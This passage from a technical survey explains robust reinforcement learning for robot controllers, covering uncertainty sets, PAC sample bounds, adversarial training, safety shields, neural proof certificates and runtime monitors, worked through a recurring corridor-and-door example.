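The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the opponent's choice for one state and action never limits its choice for another. Researchers call a set of possible opponent choices with this property sa-rectangular because, like a rectangle, it contains every combination of the values allowed on each side.

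A rectangular set often can't capture what a designer knows about an environment. Suppose the corridor has two doors in a row, which shut with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the designer knows that q₁ + q₂ is at most 0.1. In the worst case, the robot gets through with probability 0.9. A rectangular set can't limit the sum, so to include every allowed pair, it must let both probabilities reach 0.1 at once. The worst case then drops to 0.9² = 0.81, which is a valid guarantee but more pessimistic than necessary.

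An s-rectangular set is less restrictive. The opponent still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of the two buildings, the robot doesn't know which of two doors leads to the goal and which to the trap. An sa-rectangular set has to allow for both doors leading to the trap, so the robot's worst-case chance of success is zero. An s-rectangular set can require that one door leads to the goal, so the robot can guarantee a ½ chance of success by tossing a coin to choose a door.

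Grand-Clément uses a similar example in which the robot returns to the same two doors after each attempt. One door always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does. With γ = 0.95, a robot that tosses a coin every time earns about 4.87, while one that tosses a coin once and then uses the good door from then on earns about 9.27. The second strategy works because the opponent had to fix the layout before the run began. If the opponent could swap the doors between attempts, the robot could learn nothing from earlier results.

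If a set is not rectangular, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof of this by Joel Goh and colleagues, in which only one state gives a reward and the opponent tries to keep the system away from it for as long as possible. The opponent can achieve the longest conceivable delay only if some route visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a graph has such a route is a well-known hard problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which solving an equation of this kind gives the right answer.

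### Building the sets from samples

Designers usually build uncertainty sets from data. They estimate each distribution from the observed frequencies and include every distribution within some distance of the estimate. A common choice is the L¹ distance, which adds up the differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. An example is the radius that He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use:

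radius = √( (2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) ).

Here n is the number of samples, k is the number of states, and δ is the permitted risk that the true distribution lies outside the set. For an action with two possible outcomes, k can be set to 2. With δ = 0.05, the radius is then 0.27 after 100 samples and 0.027 after 10,000.

Grand-Clément states that if such a set contains the true distributions with probability 0.95, then with probability at least 0.95 the chosen policy earns at least its calculated worst-case reward in the true environment. This follows because the true reward can't be lower than the minimum over the set when the set contains the true distributions. The guarantee assumes that the samples came from fixed distributions and that these still apply when the controller is in use.

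### The door game with a robust learner

Suppose the robot in the door game receives a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by 0.95 per step. The loop takes three steps and is worth 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. The corridor takes two steps and is worth 0.95² × (1 − q) = 0.9025(1 − q), where q is the probability that the door shuts. The corridor is the better route when q is below 5%.

The learner doesn't know q. It sends the robot through the corridor N times, and the door stays open every time. The learner then allows for every q up to the 95% upper limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and assumes the worst:

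| Clean trips N | Upper limit on q | Worst-case value of corridor | Value of loop | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.669 | 0.857 | loop |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.817 | 0.857 | loop |
| 58 | 5.03% | 0.8571 | 0.8574 | loop |
| 59 | 4.95% | 0.8578 | 0.8574 | corridor |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.900 | 0.857 | corridor |

Up to 58 trips, the robust learner rejects the corridor, as does the solver of the reactive game, which rejects it because the door can shut. After one more clean trip, the learner takes the corridor. With the additional data, it no longer guards against the door shutting, while the game solution still does.

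For a door that shuts by chance, this is reasonable. If the door shut on 10% of crossings, the probability of 59 clean trips would be only 0.2%, so the data would rarely mislead the learner. If the door shuts on one crossing in 10,000, the corridor earns more on average. But if a caretaker held the door open for 59 trips and now means to shut it, the corridor is worth nothing. The calculated worst case of 0.8578 covers only doors that shut at random on at most 4.95% of crossings.

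A stricter confidence level delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. At 99.9999% confidence, the learner switches to the corridor after 270 trips. With the L¹ radius above and δ = 0.05, it switches after 738 trips.

The discount factor determines how much risk the learner accepts to save one step. With γ = 0.99 the learner switches to the corridor after 299 clean trips, and with γ = 0.999 after 2,995. Without any discount, the loop is worth exactly 1 and the corridor at most 1 − q. The upper limit on q never reaches zero, so the learner keeps to the loop however many clean trips it records. This holds only if the loop never fails. If the loop failed on one trip in 1,000, the learner would again switch after 2,995 clean trips through the corridor.

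Some distances remove the caution even sooner. Grand-Clément lists the Kullback–Leibler divergence among the usual choices. For a candidate distribution p and an estimate p̂, it is commonly calculated as

Σ p(s′) × ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)).

If the door has always stayed open, the estimated probability of "shut" is zero, and the divergence is infinite for any p that gives "shut" a positive probability. The uncertainty set excludes every such p, however large its radius, so the learner takes the corridor after a single trip with the door open. Swapping p and p̂ in the formula avoids this problem.

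Robust training protects a controller against the distributions in the uncertainty set, but a set sized by data shrinks around what the data contained. To stay protected against moves missing from the data, the designer has to set part of the uncertainty using other knowledge. For example, a designer who knows that a person operates the door can let q range from 0 to 1 permanently. The corridor is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the learner takes the loop no matter how many clean trips have been recorded.

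### Learning to win a game without a model

A learning method can also play both sides of a game and find a good strategy without a model. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for any LTL specification. In a stochastic game, the controller and the environment each choose actions in their own states, and an action may have a random outcome. The method is given each side's available actions, but not where they lead or with what probability.

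The best worst-case strategy can look strange. In one of their examples, a robot must eventually stay at a charging station forever. If it goes down from the entrance, it reaches the station sooner or later, but an adversary can keep moving it away again, so its worst-case chance of success is zero. If it goes up, it also heads for the station, but with probability 0.1 it gets stuck there. Getting stuck satisfies the specification, so going up succeeds with probability 0.1 in the worst case and is the better choice.

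The method translates the specification into rewards as follows:

1. It turns the LTL formula into a parity automaton, which follows the run and assigns a number, called a color, to each step. The run satisfies the formula if the largest color that keeps recurring forever is odd.
2. It combines each state of the game with each state of the automaton, which keeps the necessary record of the past.
3. It chooses a small number λ. If there are κ colors, numbered from 0, a state with an odd color c earns a reward of λ^(κ−c), and a state with an even color earns nothing.
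4. It gives each state its own discount factor, 1 − λ^(κ−c), so that states with larger colors discount the future more heavily.

The requirement "visit G again and again" needs only two colors, 1 for G and 0 for everything else. A visit to G earns λ and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − λ. Every other step earns nothing and reduces later rewards less, multiplying them by 1 − λ². With λ = 0.01, a robot that returns to G every ten steps earns a total of about 0.92, and one that visits G five times and never returns earns at most 0.05. With λ = 0.001, the totals are about 0.99 and 0.005. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of strategies, the average total approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as λ approaches zero.

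The method then learns with minimax Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After an action leads from s to s′, it moves the estimate a little towards

reward(s) + discount(s) × (best Q at s′),

where "best" means the highest value if the controller acts at s′ and the lowest if the environment does. In the door game, the value of the corridor is therefore the lower of the values of "open" and "shut". As when a solver works through the game graph, the frequency of "shut" doesn't matter.

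But the learner has to try "shut" often enough to find out where it leads. Until it has tried the move once, Q(corridor, shut) is the number the programmer entered at the start. If that number is 0, the robot avoids the corridor, and if it is 1, the robot may well take it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, an earlier paper by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, notes that the estimates converge to the right values as long as training tries every action in every state infinitely often.

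To meet this condition, the learning method chooses both the controller's and the environment's actions, some of them at random. Like the earlier method in which both sides cooperate during training, it works in a simulator but not against an opponent who withholds a move.

### Results in grid worlds

The earlier paper tested the approach on grids of 25 cells. In one task, the robot had to travel back and forth between two kinds of cells without leaving a safe area, while the environment could push it sideways. The method found a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 whatever the environment does. This took 128,000 practice runs of 1,000 steps each, or about 128 million steps.

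In another task, a second agent chased the robot. Each agent had at least a 0.2 probability of getting trapped when crossing between the top and bottom of the grid. The robot learned to stay in its zone until the pursuer entered it, since the pursuer might get trapped while crossing. This game had 625 states, counting the positions of both agents, and training took 512,000 runs.

With seven colors and λ = 0.01, the reward scheme gives color 0 a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, which makes learning extremely slow. In the 2024 paper, Bozkurt and colleagues address this by starting with a single color and adding others only when the run keeps visiting states that need them. On one grid, the basic version took about 100 million steps to converge, while the new version was much faster. A competing method had still not converged after a billion steps, because its chance of receiving any reward was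 about one in 100 million.

For each grid, the researchers used the model checker PRISM to calculate the most damaging adversary, then measured how well the learned strategies did against it. This calculation required the full model of the game, which the learner never saw.

They couldn't do this for versions of the task in which the robot moves continuously, so they wrote an adversary by hand that pushed or pulled the robot depending on which side of an obstacle the robot was on. They then did 1,000 test runs of 100 steps each. Because the specification concerns infinite runs, they counted a finite run as a success if the largest color in its second half was odd and made up at least 20% of the steps. The results are therefore estimates against one adversary, although the researchers considered that adversary optimal.

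The convergence proof gives no criterion for when to stop training. It requires λ to be small enough, and how small depends on the unknown game. Bozkurt and colleagues mention that a PAC version is possible if the minimum transition probability is known, but it could be arbitrarily slow.

### Robust PAC learning of games

In many situations, both sides act at the same moment, as when two cars merge into one lane. He and Parker give a PAC method for two-player games of this kind. The players need not be enemies, so the method looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It works in rounds:

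1. For each state and each pair of actions, build an L¹ uncertainty set from the samples so far.
2. If all the sets are small enough, look for a pair of strategies that is close to an equilibrium under every distribution in the sets, and stop.
3. Otherwise, treat every combination with too few samples as a target. Choose the players' actions so that the worst-case probability of reaching a target is as high as possible.
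4. Run the game with these actions, add the new samples and begin the next round.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, or correctly reports that the game has no exact equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of runs it needs is at most proportional to

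R² × H⁴ × |S|² × |A| / (p_reach × ε²).

R is the largest reward, H the number of steps in a run, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of action pairs. The quantity p_reach is a lower limit on the chance that the players, if they try, reach any given combination the method has to sample. Under this bound, runs twice as long require 16 times as many samples.

He and Parker tested the method on six small games. In every game with an exact equilibrium, it returned strategies as good as the exact solution. In one game without an exact equilibrium, it reported in all ten trials that none existed. In another, it returned an approximate equilibrium, which the guarantee allows.

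Even tiny games took many runs. With ε = 0.2, a game with four states and three steps took 5.9 million runs, and the hardest of the four games used to compare exploration methods took 43 million. Choosing actions at random instead of aiming for poorly sampled combinations raised that 43 million to 730 million.

The method assumes that a single learner controls both players during training, that the players can reach every combination they need to sample, and that the learner knows the support of every transition in advance. He and Parker leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

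Knowing the support solves much of the problem of rare moves. If the environment operates the door in the door game, each of its actions has only one outcome, so the support is the complete model and the learner needs no samples. If the door shuts by chance, the learner knows that "shut" is possible, and that outcome stays in the uncertainty set however many trials pass without the door shutting. In He and Parker's software, every possible outcome keeps a probability of at least 0.00001.

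If the robot only has to reach its goal and there is no discount, the corridor is then worth at most 0.99999 in the worst case, and the loop is worth 1. The loop is always better, but the difference is much less than the permitted error of 0.2, so a PAC guarantee would still allow the robot to take the corridor.

### Neural networks as adversaries

These methods store a number or a distribution for every state, which is impossible for a walking robot or a car with a camera. For such systems, researchers train neural networks for both the controller and the environment. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which treats training as a zero-sum game. One network, the protagonist, learns the task, while the other earns a reward whenever the protagonist does badly. Training usually alternates between the two.

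*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) explains that the adversary may interfere with the protagonist's actions, its observations or the physics of its surroundings. This interference exposes the protagonist to difficult situations that ordinary sampled runs seldom contain, and can help a policy trained in simulation work on a real machine. The designer still decides what the adversary may do, so a walking robot trained only against sideways pushes learns nothing specific about a failed motor.

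This approach still has an uncertainty set, which consists of everything the adversary network could do within its permitted forces or changes. The robust Bellman equation takes an exact minimum over the set, but the adversary network only approximates that minimum, and how closely it does so depends on how well it was trained.

Designers can also replay failures from other sources during training, such as the violations that a falsification tool finds. How often they replay them can change which route the robot learns to take. Suppose the door shuts on one crossing in 10,000, but the designer makes it shut in a share f of the training runs. With a discount factor of 0.95, the corridor's value in training is then 0.9025(1 − f). An ordinary learner still chooses the corridor if f is 4%, but switches to the loop if f is 10%. With the real door, which rarely shuts, this switch reduces the robot's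 average reward by about 5%.

Replaying a failure protects the controller only against that failure and others the network treats as similar. The Go programs retrained on their known defeats, for example, still lost to new variants of the same attack.

### Why adversarial training may not settle

Training two networks against each other is harder than training one, because each changes the problem the other is trained to solve. Suppose a building has two doors to the goal, and a caretaker shuts one of them before the robot arrives. If the robot prefers the left door, the caretaker learns to shut it. The robot then learns to use the right door, the caretaker learns to shut that one, and the robot goes back to the left.

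This can happen even with small, careful adjustments. Let the robot choose the left door with probability ½ + x, and let the caretaker shut the left door with probability ½ + y. The robot's chance of success is

(½ + x)(½ − y) + (½ − x)(½ + y) = ½ − 2xy.

The solution of the game is x = y = 0, where both sides toss a coin and neither can improve. Suppose both sides adjust their probabilities at the same time, each in proportion to how quickly the change would help it. With a step size of 0.05, the rules are

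x → x − 0.1y and y → y + 0.1x.

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. The two strategies circle the solution about once every 63 steps while moving away from it, and after 100 steps they are about 64% further from it than at the start. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a robot that favors one door, and a caretaker who knows this can beat it more than half the time.

Smaller steps or alternating updates can reduce the drift in this example, but real training has further difficulties. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that adversarial training can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory. With neural networks, the objective generally has many local optima for both players, so the two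 networks may also stop improving at a point that is not a solution.

One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries instead of only the latest one. In the two-door example, if the robot trains against one caretaker who shuts the left door and another who shuts the right, it can't gain by always choosing the same door. *DiffFP* (2025) describes several methods of this type. Policy-Space Response Oracles keep a pool of strategies and repeatedly add a new one trained to do well against a mixture of those already in it. Adversarially Robust Control trains a self-driving car against several adversaries at once and keeps its behavior close to recorded driving, so that it doesn't adapt too narrowly to those adversaries.

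Training against a population takes more computation, and each additional member tends to bring less benefit than the one before. *DiffFP* also notes that designers with a limited budget must cut short the training of each new strategy. The population then fills with poorly trained opponents, and a controller can beat all of them without being ready for a well-trained one.

### What a trained adversary can prove

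*UACER* (2025) tests its finished controller as the attack on KataGo did, by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. During training, it also tests the controller without an adversary under a range of masses and friction coefficients, and reports the average reward. That average can stay high even if one combination of mass and friction makes the controller fail badly, so it doesn't measure the worst case.

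A test against a trained adversary, like any trial against a particular opponent, gives only an upper bound on the controller's worst-case success. If the controller succeeds 70% of the time against the trained adversary, a stronger one that training did not find may reduce that rate to 10% or zero.

An unsuccessful attack can therefore mean either that the controller is robust or that the adversary learned badly. For example, if the door shuts only for one combination of 20 switches, an adversary has nothing to learn from until it hits that combination. After it has tried 100,000 different combinations, there is still about a 90% chance that the controller looks safe.

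In a small model, a solver can compute the worst case for a fixed policy over a rectangular uncertainty set, either exactly or with a known error. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst environment is then itself an MDP, in which the environment chooses the distributions and earns the negative of the controller's reward. A neural adversary works on the same kind of problem but provides no bound on its error, so we can't tell from its result how much more damage was possible.

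Without a solver, researchers can at least try many adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) examined how much the results depend on an adversary's training settings, such as its learning rate. For each defended agent, the researchers identified the 5% of settings that did the most damage. These sets overlapped little between agents, so settings that work well against one defense often fail against another. A designer who tests a new controller with the attack that broke an older one may therefore overestimate how robust the new one is.

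The paper therefore tested every agent against 1,296 adversaries of one type, 600 of another and 432 of a third. Earlier studies had used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. If each adversary independently has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a serious weakness, a test with 30 adversaries misses it 86% of the time, one with 216 misses it 34% of the time, and one with 1,296 misses it about 0.15% of the time.

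These figures rest on the same reasoning as clean trials, except that the samples are adversaries instead of runs. They estimate how likely another adversary from the same family, trained in the same way, would be to succeed, but they don't cover a different type of attack, or a person who studies the controller and finds a move that none of the trained adversaries could make.

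## Using a model to check or restrict a learned policy

If a trained adversary fails to beat a controller, a better adversary might still succeed. A designer with a model of the environment's moves can rule this out, at least for those moves, and still use learning to find the policy. The designer can learn the policy first and check it afterwards, or compute the safe moves in advance and let learning choose among them. The designer can also train a second function that serves as a proof, and have a separate program check it.

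### Checking a finished policy

Once the designer has fixed the policy, only the environment has choices left. A model checker then works out which states the environment can bring about:

1. It begins with the starting state.
2. For each state found so far, it adds every state that can come next. At a controller state this is the one the policy picks, and at an environment state it is all of them.
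3. When nothing new appears, it looks for a bad state among those it has found.

If the robot always takes the corridor in the door game, the checker finds the start, then the corridor, then the goal and the trap. The policy can therefore fail, and the path to the trap shows how. If the robot always takes the loop, the checker finds only the start, loop 1, loop 2 and the goal, which proves that the robot never enters the trap, whatever the door does. To check that the robot eventually reaches the goal, the checker also looks for a cycle that avoids the goal, such as the trap's move back to itself.

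The checker handles each edge of the graph once. It uses only the policy's choice in each state, so the policy can be a table or a neural network. The result is a proof about the model, and it contains no estimates except any already in the model.

### Neural networks and continuous states

If there are finitely many states, the checker can run the network once on each. But a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the checker has to check whole regions of states at a time. A common technique, interval bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each neuron's output.

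The ranges contain every possible value but are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the technique treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over layers and time steps until the checker can no longer confirm that a safe policy is safe. Smaller regions give tighter ranges, but dividing each of six quantities into ten parts makes a million regions.

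An exact check is possible for networks whose neurons output zero when their input is below a threshold and pass the input on when it is above. The checker splits the problem into cases by which neurons have inputs above the threshold. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although a solver can rule out many of them at once.

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) also reports that the tools then available for systems under neural-network control covered only a fixed length of time and only systems without randomness.

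### Learning within a set of safe moves

If a policy fails the check after long training, the designer has to retrain it and may get another unsafe one. Computing the safe moves first avoids this. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses a permissive strategy, which may allow several moves in a situation. Every run that follows the strategy meets the specification. A learning method then looks for the allowed moves that earn the most reward.

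For a safety requirement, solving the game already provides such a strategy. The designer keeps every controller move that stays inside the safe set. In the door game with the specification "never in the trap", this removes the move into the corridor and leaves only the loop, so there is nothing to learn. In a building with a hundred safe routes, though, learning could find the quickest.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on two robots taking turns on a grid. The controlled robot had to avoid the other one. It earned a reward whenever the two stood diagonally next to each other, but it could discover this only by trying. On a 3-by-3 grid, computing the allowed moves took 0.1 seconds and learning took about 4 seconds. On a 10-by-10 grid, computing the allowed moves took 5 minutes and learning took 13 minutes on a laptop.

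### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put the restriction in a separate component, the shield, which works with any learning method. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Because the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions in this second setup, the post-shield has to stay in place after training.

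One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would bring the tank from 93 to 99. It also makes sure the valve opens before the level gets too low.

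Between these limits, the learner selects actions to save heating energy. The designers did not know how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield does not need this information. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification holds throughout training and use, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could cause a violation afterward. The reward has no such guarantee, so how well the learner does within the shield's limits must still be estimated from sampled runs.

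### Results with and without a shield

In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone flew in the same area. They computed the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded drone never violated the safety requirement, while the unshielded drone kept violating it until it learned not to. Both ended with a similar average reward, but the shielded drone reached it in a fraction of the time because it did not have to learn collision avoidance.

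Shields don't always speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help a learner generalize, and that a post-shield can confuse the learner if the reward for the replacement action is credited to the action the learner proposed. Giving the shield a ranked list of actions helps. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

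### Shields that allow some risk

Sometimes no action is safe against everything the environment might do. If a gust can always push a drone into a building, a worst-case shield blocks every action. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the probability of reaching a bad state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible after that action.

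Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a drone flying past buildings in wind that displaced it with probability 0.05 at each step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward. With the other two, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than without a shield.

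The threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, so the total risk over a run can exceed it. In an example from the review, a risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, a safe action never does, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could take only safe actions afterward. An agent that takes the risky action all four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

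*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities during training and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. This requires less advance knowledge, but safety then also depends on the samples, so the experiments count the episodes that turned out unsafe.

### Why "eventually" is harder to enforce

If each move keeps the run inside the safe set, so does any sequence of those moves. But a run can fail to reach its goal even if every move leaves the goal reachable. Suppose the robot in the door game can also wait at the start. It can still take the loop after waiting once or a thousand times, but if it always waits, it never arrives. A shield can prevent this failure by forbidding waiting, but that also rules out policies that would have waited for a while and then succeeded.

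For this reason, a strategy that includes every winning policy always exists for safety requirements but not for LTL in general. The designer can add a deadline, which turns "eventually" into a safety requirement. Wen and colleagues measured what this costs on the 3 by 3 grid, where the robot now also had to keep returning to one of two cells. They limited the number of moves between visits and recorded the learned reward, which could not exceed 10:

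| Limit on moves between visits | Learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless permissive strategy) | 5.74 | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 seconds |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 seconds |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 seconds |

The strategy in the first row has no deadline, but it cannot track past moves, so it excludes many policies that would also work. A looser deadline gives the robot more freedom to earn reward, but the shield has to count more moves and the learner has more situations to explore.

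A shield can also block only the moves that make the goal unreachable, such as a detour that would drain a drone's battery. Whether the drone then reaches the goal depends on the learner. Könighofer and colleagues note that the learner will eventually find a way there if, for example, it keeps trying random actions occasionally.

### How much of a model a shield needs

Learning is attractive mainly because it works without a model. If a designer has a model good enough to prove safety, computing the whole policy from that model may seem simpler than learning it.

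This objection is correct for the door game, where the shield leaves only one route, but not for the water tank, where the model includes the flow rates and omits the energy use that the learner has to minimize. A shield's model needs to include only the part of the environment that affects safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples of features it can ignore. With 100 positions, 100 possible destinations and 20 temperatures, the full model has 200,000 states and the shield's model has 100. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though realistic applications may need far more.

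The safety part can also be imprecise, provided it allows too many environment moves rather than too few. If the designers of the water tank knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 84 litres instead of 93. The guarantee would be just as strong, but the learner would have fewer actions to choose from. In another experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. This was enough to prevent every crash, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

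The reply is weaker when safety depends on things that are hard to model. For a car among pedestrians, the safety-relevant part of the model includes how people move and what the camera fails to recognize. A shield can keep the car out of every state marked "collision", but it can't make the vision system classify a pedestrian correctly. Even simple models take expertise to write, and according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this has kept shields out of ordinary reinforcement learning practice. The paper extends Tempest, a tool that computes shields, and supplies ready-made models for a set of grid worlds.

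A designer can also combine a shield with a check of the finished network, as in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The shield does not need to intervene where the check proves that the network is safe.

### Learning a proof and checking it

Certificates, such as the ranks that fall on average until the robot arrives, can also handle continuous states, and they need no time limit. With a known model, checking a certificate is a calculation, so an untrusted neural network can produce the certificate.

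Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey methods that work this way:

1. A learner trains a network to serve as the certificate for a given policy.
2. A verifier checks the certificate's conditions in every state of the model.
3. If they hold, the procedure ends with a proof.
4. Otherwise, the verifier returns states where they fail. The learner adds these to its training data, adjusts the certificate and possibly the policy, and tries again.

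The usual specification is to reach a target with probability at least ρ without entering an unsafe state first. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, state the conditions on the certificate V, which is never negative:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
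- In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the policy makes V fall on average by at least some fixed amount.

In any run that ends in an unsafe state, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ). Because V decreases on average, the probability of such a rise is at most 1 − ρ.

Suppose the robot in the door game takes the corridor, the door shuts on one crossing in 200, and the designer wants to prove a success probability of 0.99. The trap then needs a value of at least 100. The learner proposes 0.9 for the start, 0.7 for the corridor, 0 for the goal and 100 for the trap. From the corridor, the average next value is 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so V falls by 0.2 on average at both steps, which completes the proof. If the door shut on one crossing in 50, the average next value would be 2, and the verifier would return the corridor as a counterexample.

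This proves only a probability for a door that shuts at random. A worst-case guarantee would require V to fall after every possible move, not just on average. The corridor fails this test if its door can shut at all, while the loop passes it with the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0.

In continuous state spaces, the verifier checks V at the points of a grid and uses a limit on how steeply V can change to cover the space between them. High success probabilities require a very fine grid. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, the steepness limit must be at least 999,999. Near the start, however, V can fall by at most 1 per step, so the grid cells there can be no more than about a millionth wide, unless the system shrinks distances. A 0.1 by 0.1 square of starting states would need at least ten billion cells.

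Badings and colleagues take logarithms of the conditions, so V only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They also calculate tighter bounds on the steepness of the networks and refine the grid only where a finer one could help. These changes let them prove success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

The policy may still be safe even if the verifier never accepts a certificate from the learner. The learner may have trained badly, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) later extended the method to omega-regular requirements, a class that includes all of LTL.

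### Planning over learned parts

A designer who cannot model the whole environment may still have a model of its layout. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) consider a robot in a warehouse with a known map of rooms. The activity of forklifts and workers inside a room is too complicated to model, but the designer can simulate it.

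For each direction in which the robot can leave a room, their method trains a policy together with a simplified model of the room. It then calculates each policy's chance of success in that model, and a planner uses these probabilities to choose a route. If one route crosses two rooms with a success probability of 0.9 each, and another crosses three rooms with 0.97 each, the planner picks the longer route because its overall probability of success is about 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the shorter one.

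The planner's choice is provably the best for the numbers it receives, but those numbers are estimates. The method measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each simplified model's predictions differ from the simulator's. About 15,000 observed transitions are enough to bound this difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The bounds for the rooms then give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for the whole journey.

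In the experiments, this guarantee was too weak to be useful. The bounds on the difference were between 0.32 and 0.78. The formula for converting such a bound into a bound on the error in the predicted value includes division by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Planning used a discount factor of 0.99, so even 0.32 gives an error bound of at least 32, although the values themselves lie between 0 and 1.

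The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from test runs. In a version of the video game Doom with eight rooms and eight opponents, the predicted discounted value was 0.242 and the observed value was 0.234. The robot reached its goal in 89% of runs, but in only 39% when the researchers raised the number of opponents to 20 without retraining. Predictions were less reliable in a grid world with nine rooms and three lives, where the predicted value was 0.434 and the observed value was 0.010.

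### Estimating only the reward

Raskin and Tsai (2024), in *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments*, use synthesis to guarantee that a system meets its specification whatever the environment does, and use samples only to improve the reward. Their example is a system that warns road crews about ice. The specification requires it to sound an alarm whenever the temperature is at or below zero, and to keep the alarm on until the temperature has been above zero for two steps in a row. The system should also give a warning before the temperature reaches zero, and it loses a point of reward for a false warning or for an alarm with no warning before it.

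No system can always warn correctly, because a falling temperature may rise again. The method therefore works from recorded temperatures:

1. It solves the game for the alarm rules, which gives the situations from which the system can still keep them forever.
2. It chooses an output for each step of the recorded sequences so that the average reward is as high as possible and the system stays in those situations.
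3. It generalizes these choices to a complete controller that keeps the alarm rules for all temperature sequences, including those not in the records.

From 100 sequences of six temperatures, the method produced a controller with 20 states. It lost an average of 0.0417 points per step on those sequences. Raskin and Tsai had generated the sequences from a known random process, so they could also calculate the long-run loss, which was 0.0707, or one penalty every 14 steps instead of every 24. The estimate from the sample was too optimistic, probably because the method had chosen its outputs to suit those sequences. The alarm rules do not depend on the sample. If the climate changed, the warnings might get worse, but the alarm would still sound at zero degrees.

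The method assumes that the environment is oblivious, meaning that the controller's outputs don't affect it. This is true of the weather but not of a driver who brakes on seeing a warning sign.

### Noticing a move outside the model

While the controller runs, a monitor can check for moves that the model leaves out by comparing each observed step with the steps the model allows. In the water tank, a rise of 5 litres in one second shows that the model is wrong, because the model allows an inflow of at most 2 litres per second.

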